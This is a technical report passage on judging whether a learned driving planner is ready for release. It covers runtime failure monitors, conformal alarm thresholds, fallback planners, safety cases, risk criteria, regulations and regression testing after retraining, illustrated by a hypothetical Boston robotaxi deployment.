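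Uncertainty estimates can be wrong. *ELLIPSE* (2026) predicts a path together with regions that should contain the true positions 90% of the time. On a deliberately difficult test set, the regions contained the true positions only 61% to 73% of the time. Adding altered examples to the calibration data raised this to 87–90%, but made the regions about twice as large or more. Without altered training data, the vehicle still ran into obstacles because the estimated uncertainty was low for wrong predictions.

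*Out-of-distribution detectors* measure how much a scene differs from the training data. *DRARL* (2025) used one to find out why an automated vehicle had disengaged. The detector wrongly identified another road user as the cause in 7.5% of 2,400 frames from "casual" disengagements, which nothing in the traffic had caused. Ignoring road users more than 20 metres away reduced this to 0.3%. The same restriction would be risky for a monitor in Boston, where an oncoming car matters from much farther away, but ignoring novelty that can't affect the plan is a good idea.

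Learned failure predictors use examples of past failures or look for signs of inconsistency. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) compared the manoeuvre described in a driving model's text output with the path the model planned. Of the 150 pairs examined, a third had unreliable texts, mostly because they described something that wasn't in the scene. The path contradicted the text in 26 of the remaining 100 pairs. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

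Even a perfect detector of contradictions would therefore raise 19 false alarms for every seven true ones, and it would miss two unsafe paths. The best automatic version reached an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the language model that made the comparison. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of contradictions found and the share of alarms that were correct.)

A monitor can also track the condition of the vehicle itself. Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) use a probabilistic network, with parameters set by experts, to estimate the vehicle's current capabilities from the quality of its components.

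### What conformal prediction guarantees

All these monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the level that triggers an alarm. *Conformal prediction* does this with a guarantee. The assessor collects n successful drives and takes the highest monitor score in each. The threshold is then the k-th smallest of these values, with

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With 199 drives and α = 5%, the threshold is the 190th value. A new successful drive is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible ranks, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 10 in 200. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses the highest score of a whole run in this way and calls the choice simple but conservative.

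The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new drive could have been any of the calibration drives. Calibration drives from Singapore don't satisfy this for a new drive in Boston. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reports that its guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment, because measurements close in time are related and because sensors, hardware and surroundings change. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) addresses the relation between measurements by treating each whole driving session as one example. It also requires the planner and the selection procedure to stay fixed after calibration.

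The guarantee also holds only on average. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate overall could raise a false alarm on every drive in heavy rain if such drives are rare. A threshold set from successful drives also gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor misses. That requires a calibration set that contains failures, as in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), which sets its threshold from runs in which a robot spilled something.

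*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* tests an alarm threshold against limits on both false alarms and missed or late alarms, and accepts no threshold if none meets both. To show with 95% confidence that a threshold fixed in advance misses at most 10% of failures, the assessor needs only 29 failures if all are caught in time, or 46 if one is missed. These must be a representative sample of the failures that would occur on the road, and failures found by a search are not.

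### TNO's hybrid method of 2021

A novelty score alone can't distinguish an unfamiliar vehicle in the ego vehicle's path from one that doesn't matter. Comi, Grappiolo and colleagues at TNO added a reasoner to make this distinction in *A Hybrid-AI Approach for Competence Assessment of Automated Driving Functions* (2021). The network they monitored isn't a planner but predicts whether another vehicle will cut in.

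For each feature, such as acceleration, the method estimates how common each value was in the training data and treats rare values as uncertain. A knowledge graph describes the vehicles and lanes in the scene. Rules written by experts give each element a *doubt* (how much to distrust the network about it) and an *importance* (how much risk it poses). A weighted average combines these into a competence value, which a linear regression extrapolates over the next two seconds. If the value falls below a threshold, control should pass to the driver.

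One simple version of the average would be

$$\text{competence}=1-\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

with importance w and doubt d. Suppose a familiar car is about to cut in (w = 3, d = 0.1) and an unfamiliar motorcycle is far behind (w = 1, d = 0.9). Competence is 0.7. If the motorcycle is alongside, so that its importance is also 3, competence falls to 0.5, and a threshold of 0.6 would trigger a handover.

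In one example, the novelty measure alone would have triggered a handover, but the reasoner raised the competence value enough to avoid it. In another, from the conference paper of the same title, the scene included a motorcycle, which the training set lacked, and the reasoner correctly classified the prediction as unreliable. These few examples show how the method works but give no detection rate. The reasoner could also cancel true alarms, so its rules for importance need as much testing as the novelty measure. Two seconds is also very little time for a driver to take over, and the Boston vehicle has no driver.

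The competence score that Braat and colleagues at TNO published in 2025 could also run on board, but it correlated too weakly with planning errors to be used to trigger a fallback.

### Competence-aware navigation of mobile robots

Robotics researchers have gone further than TNO in using a competence estimate to change the plan. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, simulated a lunar vehicle that encountered astronauts and equipment missing from its training images. One network reconstructed each camera image, and a poor reconstruction indicated something unfamiliar. A second network did the same for separate regions of the image. The table gives results from 50 trials per version.

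| Competence information | Response | Reached the goal | Had a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 70% |
| Whole image | Back up and turn | 10% | 4% |
| Regions | Back up and turn | 90% | 10% |
| Whole image and regions | Choose a path around unfamiliar regions | 100% | 4% |

With only a score for the whole image, the vehicle was safe but ran out of time in 90% of trials. The regional scores let it keep moving. The remaining collisions came partly from obstacles outside the camera's view, because the vehicle had no memory of what it had passed.

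*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to choosing a route. The robot learned which parts of an image cause errors in its depth estimates, used those errors to predict navigation failures, and updated the probability of getting through each section of the map. It completed 97 of 100 simulated tasks and all 31 real ones. A method that only counted past failures at each place completed only 83% of tasks in simulation and 73% and 80% in the two real experiments, because the robot using it had to fail at a place before it would avoid it.

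The predictor recognised more than 70% of failures in an unfamiliar simulated environment. Most of its errors involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples, which are the cases where a monitor would be most useful. It ran five times a second on a laptop, which is slower than many planners run.

A Boston operator could use the same routing idea to avoid junctions where the monitor often raises alarms. The results don't apply to city traffic, because a car in a junction often can't stop or back up safely, while a slow robot usually can.

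### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is beyond the planner, and a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 scenes it raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. With π for the share of scenes beyond the planner, c for the share caught and f for the share wrongly flagged,

$$P(\text{beyond the planner}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{90}{5085}\approx1.8\%$$

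A vehicle that encounters 100 scenes an hour would have five false alarms an hour and one true alarm every eleven hours. If every alarm caused a stop, the service would be unusable.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector also misses more dangerous scenes. If the scores of safe and dangerous scenes follow bell curves of equal width, reducing the share of safe scenes flagged from 5% to 0.1% also reduces the share of dangerous scenes caught from 90% to 43%. About 30% of alarms would then be true.

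Another option is to raise an alarm only when two monitors agree. If their errors were independent, two such monitors would catch 81% of the dangerous scenes and wrongly flag 0.25% of the others, and 24% of the joint alarms would be true. In practice the errors are rarely independent, so the assessor has to measure how often both monitors flag dangerous scenes and how often both flag safe ones. Rabiee and colleagues' robot uses an agreement rule, accepting a predicted failure only if two networks support it.

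The right threshold also depends on the response. Let B be the harm that a response prevents when the planner would have failed, and C the harm it causes when the planner would have been fine. Responding is worthwhile if the probability p of a failure satisfies

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If slowing down has B = 200 and C = 1, it is justified when p is above 0.5%. If a full stop has B = 400 and C = 20, it is justified only when p is above 4.8%. At p = 1.8%, the vehicle should therefore slow down and keep going. These harm values are invented. In practice, p must be the probability that the plan fails, which is lower than the probability that the scene is unfamiliar, because planners handle many unfamiliar scenes correctly.

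Sima and colleagues' fallback test shows how much a severe response to alarms can reduce progress. When their monitor raised an alarm, the system replaced the planner's path with the nearest of 20 cautious ones. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to 8.2. Their detection figures imply that the monitor flags 30% of frames, which could lower the progress score by at most 30 points. The fallback must therefore have been active in at least 78% of frames, so the assessor should always ask for the number of alarms in the same run as the driving score.

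Sima and colleagues update part of the network while it drives to reduce its uncertainty. This kept progress at 85.9 and raised the overall score from 90.3 to 92.6. But the updated network is no longer the one the assessor tested, and in one of the paper's examples the update could not correct a confident mistake.

### Arbitration between a learned and a rule-based planner

A second planner is a less disruptive fallback than a stop. Mosaic, which Le Large and colleagues published in April 2026, combines FlowDrive\* and PDM-Closed. It rejects either planner's plan if that plan would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming other road users kept their speed and direction. If both plans pass, Mosaic picks the one with the better score. If neither passes, it brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

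Both planners already had an internal collision check, but it worked only below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and braked about half as hard. The table gives results for Val14's 1,118 scenarios in reactive traffic.

| Planner and check | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, internal check | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\*, internal check | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed, shared check | 17 | 28 |
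| FlowDrive\*, shared check | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 |
| Both planners, shared check | 16 | 17 |

The stricter check reduced collisions. Adding a second planner did not reduce them further, but it improved the driving, with fewer scenarios scoring zero. Running both planners took 2.0 seconds of computing per scenario, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive\* alone.

PDM-Closed's plan failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive\*'s in 0.37%. If these failures were independent, both plans would fail in about three of the 166,806 steps. Both failed in 197, about 70 times as many. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since one dangerous moment covers several steps and some scenes leave no good plan. Still, in about a third of the steps where the learned planner's plan failed, the rule-based planner's plan also failed and so could not replace it.

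The emergency stop doesn't have to pass the check. Similarly, *AutoAgent0* (2026) verifies recovery manoeuvres before executing them and monitors them afterwards, but its last-resort braking has no such assurance. An unchecked stop could be dangerous in a left turn. Suppose an oncoming car is 40 metres away at 10 m/s and the ego vehicle needs 3.5 seconds to clear the car's lane. At constant speed the car arrives after 4 seconds, so the turn is feasible. If it accelerates at 3 m/s², it arrives after 2.8 seconds. By the time a two-second check detects the problem, the ego vehicle may already be in the oncoming lane, where stopping is the worst response.

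### When planner and monitor share a blind spot

An operator might argue that a planner with one failure in 10,000 turns, combined with a monitor that catches 90%, fails once in 100,000. This holds only if the monitor catches 90% of *this planner's* failures and the fallback always works. For failure modes m with rates λ, the remaining rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{rest}}=\sum_m \lambda_m\,(1-c_m r_m)$$

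where c is the share that the monitor catches in time and r is the share of those in which the fallback prevents the harm. Harm caused by false alarms comes on top.

Suppose the monitor catches all 41 collisions with accelerating oncoming cars and all 13 with slowing cars from the Boston failure search, but none of the six with overtaking cyclists. It would catch 90% of the collisions found. But collisions with overtaking cyclists account for 450 of the 501 expected serious injuries per million hours, so the monitor would prevent only about 10% of serious injuries, even with a perfect fallback.

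Such a gap is likely wherever the planner and monitor depend on the same thing. If the perception software misses the cyclist, a rule check that reads the same object list treats the lane as empty too. Mosaic's results can't show how often this would happen, because nuPlan tests run without perception software. But four of Mosaic's 16 collisions came from noise in the recorded object positions and the constant-speed forecast, which every configuration with the shared check had in common. A check that bypasses the object list is more independent. For example, Sima and colleagues mention that the planner TransFuser brakes whenever its lidar detects an obstacle.

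The assessor can test for shared blind spots by deleting a cyclist from the object list, or delaying the detection by a second, and recording whether any monitor reacts. The assessor should also run the monitor on the planted faults and every failure mode found in the search, with the fallback switched on. To count false alarms, the assessor can run the monitor during ordinary supervised driving without letting its output affect the vehicle. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one false alarm per 100 hours requires about 300 hours of driving with no false alarms.

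For the Singapore-trained planner, a good novelty detector would flag nearly every left turn across oncoming traffic in Boston. Those alarms would be correct, but they would trigger the vehicle's fallback many times an hour. A monitor can compensate for a missing competence only if the vehicle rarely needs that competence, so the operator would have to retrain the planner or remove those turns from the ODD.

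## Deciding whether to release

The Boston assessor now has evidence about the planner's training data, simulated driving, shortcuts, failures, failure rate and monitor. A *safety case* connects that evidence to the release decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that has to be true for the release to be safe, for example that the planner yields to cyclists when it pulls out around a stopped van. The evidence might be 1,000 simulated runs with an overtaking cyclist. The argument is the reason those runs support the claim, perhaps that they cover the cyclist speeds recorded in Boston. An assumption is something the argument depends on but the evidence doesn't establish, for example that the perception software will report the cyclist in time. If that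 assumption is false, the claim can be false even though every test result is correct.

The top claim for Boston might be that this version of the planner is acceptably safe for driverless service on surface streets with limits up to 30 mph, day and night, in rain up to 8 mm an hour. It depends on five narrower claims:

1. The competence list covers what the vehicle will meet in this ODD.
2. The planner has every competence on the list, to the stated criterion.
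3. Simulated results hold on the road, within stated conditions.
4. The remaining failures cause no more harm than the acceptance criterion allows.
5. The monitor and fallback work wherever the argument relies on them.

The first claim is probably the weakest, since about 0.6% of scenarios in the Boston test drives were of a previously unseen type. People who write safety cases usually want the planner released, so it helps to write next to each claim what observation would refute it. For the third claim, that could be a left turn that the planner passes in simulation but fails on the test track.

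### One row per competence

Assessing the second claim requires a table. Suppose the assessor fixed these pass marks in advance: at least 95% of runs passed with every traffic model, no harmful shortcut, a remedy for every avoidable collision, and an upper limit of 75 failures per million km. A failure here is any breach of the criterion, and most breaches cause no collision. The closed-loop scenarios are deliberately demanding, while the upper limits refer to ordinary traffic. All the figures are invented, and some come from earlier steps.

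| Competence | Training encounters | Closed loop, worst traffic | Paired tests | Avoidable collisions found | Upper limit per million km | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 0 | 70% | Ignores the oncoming car at 12 of 50 sites | 41 | 126 | Catches all 41, but flags nearly every turn | Fail |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | 140 | 96% | Relied on its own heading; a new rule prevents this | 6, none with the rule | 53 | Missed all 6, not relied on | Pass with rule |
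| Work zone | 220 | 95% | No shortcut found | 0 | 72 | Not relied on | Pass |
| Cut-in | 900 | 97% | No shortcut found | 0 | 60 | Not relied on | Pass |

All the training encounters come from left-hand traffic, so the first column is weak evidence in every row. The evidence is weakest for the left turn, because the planner was trained on many left turns in which nobody had to wait for an oncoming car.

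The failed row also matters for total harm. In the failure search, collisions with accelerating oncoming cars caused an estimated 50 serious injuries per million hours. At an average speed of 25 km/h, that is about 3.2 per million miles, or 15 times the human rate of 0.21 in Waymo's comparison.

Comparing the columns in a row can reveal contradictions. Before the operator added the rule for stopped vehicles, the simulations gave an upper limit of 53 failures per million km, but the search results implied about 120 collisions with cyclists over the same distance. These figures contradict each other, probably because the simulations contained too few overtaking cyclists. The table is based on the assumption that the operator then added the rule and put more overtaking cyclists in the simulations, and that new runs again gave a limit of 53.

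The three rows that pass do not fully support the fourth claim. Their upper limits add up to 185 failures per million km, while the human rate of serious injury is about 0.13 per million km. The case therefore still needs evidence that fewer than one failure in 1,400 causes a serious injury, which is plausible if most failures are short headways.

### What to do about the left turn

Retraining on Boston recordings is the most direct remedy and the only one of the four options that could give the planner the missing competence. It also changes the whole network, so the assessor has to repeat the tests behind the other three rows. The developer should keep some junctions out of the training data so that they can be used in those tests.

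Restricting the ODD is quicker. The operator could route the vehicles around every left turn that lacks its own arrow, usually by making three right turns instead. Replacing 200 such left turns per 1,000 km this way would add 600 right turns, each across a crosswalk and often a cycle lane. Right turns would need their own row in the table before release. The vehicles must also keep to the restriction when a closed road forces a detour.

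The operator could instead add a coded rule that blocks the turn unless the gap is large enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, is a starting point for choosing the minimum gap. Under the regulation, oncoming traffic should normally not have to slow down. The regulation allows a smaller gap in dense traffic, based on an oncoming driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, that driver needs 32 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in 3.2 seconds at constant speed.

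If the ego vehicle needs 3.5 seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and the other car must still be 3.2 seconds away at that moment, the other car has to be 67 metres away when the turn begins. Even if its driver accelerates at 3 m/s² throughout, the other car will still be 13 metres from the crossing point when the ego vehicle has cleared the lane. The rule would therefore prevent this kind of collision, but it would also cause long waits in busy traffic. Because the rule checks only the gap, another check would be needed for other errors, such as a planner trained in left-hand traffic turning into the wrong lane.

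The assessor should refuse a proposal if none of these remedies is feasible, or if the evidence is too poor to judge them. In the example track comparison, the simulator missed four of eleven real left-turn failures, so passing in simulation would not be enough to approve a repaired turn. For this proposal, the assessor should refuse the requested ODD, but could approve a smaller one without unprotected left turns once the planner has passed the right-turn tests and the evidence on injuries is available.

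### How Continental released a prototype

Developers also use ODD restrictions in practice. Strauß, Pinke and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development*, describe how the supplier Continental decided whether a prototype shuttle could operate. The team defined the vehicle and its intended use, analysed that use, and then approved or rejected it. To keep the task manageable, they analysed only one route. They divided it into short sections and listed the manoeuvres, road layout, signs and road users to expect in each.

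The team used two analyses to find hazards. One started from possible accidents and worked back to their causes, including human error and inadequate specifications. The other traced the effects of a failure in each critical component. The team then assigned a countermeasure to each hazard. For example, where parked vehicles could hide a pedestrian, the shuttle drove more slowly and the safety operator on board had instructions to pay special attention. The team also used the operator's reaction time to calculate the shortest permissible distance to objects.

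A Boston operator could likewise release one street at a time and add streets as the evidence grows. The countermeasures don't carry over as easily, because several depend on a person who can stop the vehicle, and Strauß and colleagues expect a safety operator to become somewhat distracted when the system works well. Component analysis is also limited for learned planners, because it considers that a component may receive a wrong command but doesn't identify the scenes in which a planner with no broken parts would send one.

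### Criteria for acceptable risk

*Better than the average driver* is the easiest criterion to measure, because crash statistics exist for human drivers. The main argument for it is that more people are injured while a system already safer than human drivers is kept off the road. However, the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and its value depends heavily on which data are used, as the two San Francisco benchmarks showed. In its comments on an EU draft, the European Transport Safety Council warns that using decades-old national averages could make roads less safe. It wants recent data for the area and service in question, and a criterion stricter than current performance.

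The EU regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At 25 km/h, this is about 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the American average of 1.09. To show from road data alone that it meets this figure, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death. The example Boston fleet of 50 cars would take roughly 250 years to drive that long, so in practice an operator can argue that its cars meet the figure but can't test this before release.

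The standard "as good as a careful and competent driver" excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison. According to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a British government publication, it is already the legal benchmark for human driving in Great Britain. Assessors can also apply it to a single manoeuvre, without waiting for crashes. But crash statistics don't separate careful and competent drivers from the rest, so there is no failure rate to compare the planner's with, and the result depends heavily on how the assessor models such a driver.

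In the earlier cut-in example, with a closing speed of 20 km/h, the UN's braking-only driver model needed a gap of about 10 metres. The EU regulation bases its requirement on what a machine can do, assuming a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². The vehicle must avoid the collision whenever the time to collision exceeds 0.71 seconds, which is a gap of 4 metres at this closing speed, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A planner that performs only as well as a careful human can therefore fail the EU requirement.

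*No unreasonable risk in any category* prevents an operator from offsetting harm to one group with benefits to another. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists over some distance, and an automated fleet injures 20 occupants and 30 cyclists. Serious injuries fall by half overall but rise by half among cyclists, so the fleet meets the average criterion and fails the category criterion.

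The objection is that a strict version can reject almost any planner. If each of 12 competences has a 5% chance of failing its test through bad luck, a sound planner fails at least one 46% of the time. Finer categories make this worse, and rare ones never have enough data. The term "unreasonable risk" can also mislead, because the EU regulation defines it as an *overall* level of risk higher than that of manual driving in comparable services and situations within the ODD. An operator can therefore argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk in the legal sense, even though cyclists are worse off.

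Some frameworks combine criteria. Under HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), new automated technology should not expose road users to unreasonable risk and should support the goal of making roads safe for everyone. For Boston, a reasonable combination would require the service to match a careful and competent driver in each competence, perform at least as well as the average driver overall, and stay within separate injury limits for broad groups such as cyclists and pedestrians. These groups are large enough for their injury rates to be measured eventually, and the combination would reject the trade in the cyclist example.

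### What the standards ask of a learned planner

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a planner misjudges a gap. Under the standard, the developer looks for hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones, and reduces the risk from them. The developer also sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derives validation targets from it, such as a number of hours without a given event. The standard does not supply these numbers, and the developer must justify them.

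UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. It lists topics the case must address, including machine learning and its training data, and calls for independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for driving performance.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is the most specific to learned components. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component and its datasets, and for an argument that the remaining errors are acceptable at the vehicle level. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system, so the planner's evidence has to fit with the evidence for perception and fallback. Both documents leave the numerical criteria for a given service, such as how many left turns a dataset needs, to the developer.

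Two developers could therefore follow all four documents and still have very different numbers of left turns in their training data. Conformity shows that a developer has addressed the right questions, but the assessor still has to judge whether the answers are adequate.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The UN regulation of June 2026 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting parties of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. A country can also give notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

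Once the regulation applies, a national type-approval authority will decide whether to allow release. In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A parallel global technical regulation takes the same approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Manufacturers and authorities are still waiting for official guidance on interpreting the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists that guidance for possible adoption in March 2027.

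Under the EU's 2022 regulation, a type-approval authority also decides whether the system can be released. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria and submits its scenarios, methods and results, including the uncertainty of the results. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and checks the safety argument with targeted spot checks and tests. If it is satisfied, the remaining risk counts as acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life. Spot checks can miss a weak competence, so the choice of what to check is important.

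The EU scheme also limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* made it possible to lift that limit, but only for automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for valet parking, while robotaxi manufacturers still propose their own.

In Great Britain, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise an automated vehicle under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. A statement of safety principles will guide the decision. By law, those principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and roads safer than they would be without those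 vehicles.

The government consulted on ten draft principles until 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles cover behaviour such as hazard anticipation and interaction with other road users, and match a competence list fairly well. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary correspondence, gives late 2027 for the full framework.

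California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve a deployment permit before a vehicle goes into service. PYMNTS reports that, under the rules of April 2026, the DMV evaluates a safety case and can revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. Light vehicles also need at least 50,000 miles of testing in each phase, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies face separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

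The required 50,000 miles is far too short a distance to establish a crash rate. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, people would average about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance. A vehicle that has none could still have a true rate of up to 60 per million miles, 16 times the human rate. The mileage requirement can expose a seriously unready system, but most of the argument for release has to come from the safety case.

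US federal law has traditionally had no approval step of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Federal officials therefore mostly examine evidence about vehicles already on the road. This may change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the American delegate at a UN session in January 2026 said the United States intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment.

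The Boston proposal is subject to the federal rules and to whatever Massachusetts and the city require, which the assessor would have to confirm separately. If neither Massachusetts nor the city requires a review of the safety case, the operator's release decision could be the last check before the planner makes its first left turn with passengers on board.

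## Re-assessing after retraining and in service

If the Boston operator retrains the planner on local left turns and asks for permission to make them, the assessor has to work out which earlier results still hold.

### Why retraining changes unrelated behaviour

A planner uses the same parameters for every scene. Each training step moves them a small distance η against the gradient g_i of the loss on a training example i. The loss in any other scene j then changes by approximately

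$$\Delta \ell_j\approx-\eta\,g_j^{\top}g_i$$

As in data attribution, training on one scene helps another if their gradients point in similar directions, and harms it if they point in opposing directions. In a network with only two parameters, the gradients might be (1, 2) for a left turn and (2, −3) for an overtaking cyclist. A training step on the left turn with learning rate η = 0.01 lowers the left turn's loss by 0.05 and raises the cyclist's by 0.04. Further training on cyclists would correct this, but a developer might fine-tune only on left turns. When a network loses earlier abilities this way, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*.

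Not all of the old evidence expires.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Competence list, pass marks, frequency of each situation | Still valid if the ODD and traffic are unchanged |
| Counts of training examples | Recount, including any data the developer dropped |
| Simulator checks | Mostly valid, unless the new planner drives in ways the checks didn't cover |
| Closed-loop scores, paired tests, failure search | Repeat |
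| Failure rates and fleet miles | Usable only with evidence that the update made nothing worse |
| Monitor thresholds | Recalibrate |

### Measured regressions

The most detailed measurements come from Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*. They split nuPlan recordings into seven groups, fine-tuned two planners on one group after another, and tested them in closed loop on 56 scenarios from all seven groups. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for one order of the groups, and the number of scenarios that each planner newly failed and newly passed.

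| Update method | PlanTF score | Newly failed / passed | Diffusion Planner score | Newly failed / passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 0.53 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Retrain all parameters | 0.26 | 19 / 4 | 0.54 | 14 / 3 |
| Train only small added layers | 0.38 | 12 / 4 | 0.32 | 28 / 2 |
| Added layers, replaying some earlier examples | 0.45 | 9 / 5 | 0.83 | 1 / 2 |
| Added layers, limiting changes that affect earlier groups | 0.41 | 9 / 3 | 0.83 | 1 / 3 |

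Across 24 runs with different seeds and orders, no method measurably improved on the original planner. Two versions of Diffusion Planner showed slight gains, but both scored below the original on a larger set of 630 scenarios. Diffusion Planner's worst result came mainly from one group, which raised the average open-loop error on the other six by about 8 metres.

A typical PlanTF update reversed the result in 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it trained on, but the overall pass rate there fell by at most 6 percentage points, so much of the change did not show in the average. Some of the reversals were due to chance, since two final planners trained with different seeds got different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

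Training on one group at a time is harsher than what a careful developer would do. When Li and colleagues trained PlanTF on all seven groups together, it scored 0.48 instead of 0.26, still below the original's 0.53. They also trained the original PlanTF themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial updates cause regressions. The results still show that open-loop error is a poor release check. Seven of the 12 PlanTF runs would have passed on at least one of two open-loop measures, but all seven scored lower than the original in closed loop, three of them by more than chance would explain.

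Other studies report forgetting after different kinds of training. *MindDrive* (2025) trained a language-based planner by reinforcement learning in simulation. The planner drove best after two passes and then got worse, which the paper attributes to forgetting. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that retraining a whole planning module by reinforcement learning gave an excellent collision score but overly cautious driving. The paper's own method forgot 41% fewer cases. According to *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, fine-tuning vision-language models on driving data erodes the general knowledge that developers hoped would help in rare situations.

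### Comparing two releases scenario by scenario

To find regressions, the assessor runs the old and new planners on the same scenarios. Suppose the old planner fails 120 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 100.

| | New planner passes | New planner fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner passes | 9,835 | 45 |
| Old planner fails | 65 | 55 |

The update fixed 65 failures and introduced 45. As with the flips in a paired test, only the scenarios whose result changed count here. McNemar's test compares the two counts, with b for the fixed failures and c for the new ones:

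$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(65-45)^2}{110}\approx3.6$$

The corresponding p-value is about 0.06, or 0.07 with the exact version that Li and colleagues use. Ignoring the pairing would give 0.18. The 95% interval for the change runs from about one additional failure to 41 fewer, so the gain is uncertain. The weaker claim that the new planner is no worse on average has better support, at roughly 97% one-sided confidence. This is the claim needed to carry over the old planner's miles.

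The 45 new failures need review whatever the p-value. Suppose all the failures are collisions, and the 65 fixed ones involve late braking, each with a 0.5% risk of serious injury. If 42 of the new failures are of the same kind and the other three involve pulling out into a cyclist, each with a 15% risk, the expected number of serious injuries in the changed scenarios doubles from 0.33 to 0.66, even though the planner fails less often.

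The assessor should rerun each new failure several times with both planners to separate real regressions from random variation, then count the fixed and new failures for each competence. Six new failures and no fixed ones in one competence would be evidence of a regression there, even if the total improves.

### Keeping the test scenarios fresh

The Boston failure search found 60 avoidable collisions, and the developer will want to train on them. Once the planner has trained on those scenarios, passing them shows only that it learned those examples. The assessor needs other scenarios with the same failure mode, at junctions that aren't in the training data.

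A test set also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good planners, and their failure counts on the 10,000 scenarios vary with a standard deviation of 10. The planner with the fewest failures will have about 19 fewer than average. Selection alone can therefore produce nearly all of the gain in the example above.

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Diffusion Planner on their generated attacks, separating training and test scenarios by map or recording period. The failure rate on the test attacks fell from 36.8% to 34.0%. Training on examples with longer following distances and harder braking by the lead vehicle lowered it further, to 24.2%. But in the unedited versions of the test scenes, the planner trained on those examples covered 4 percentage points less of the recorded driver's distance.

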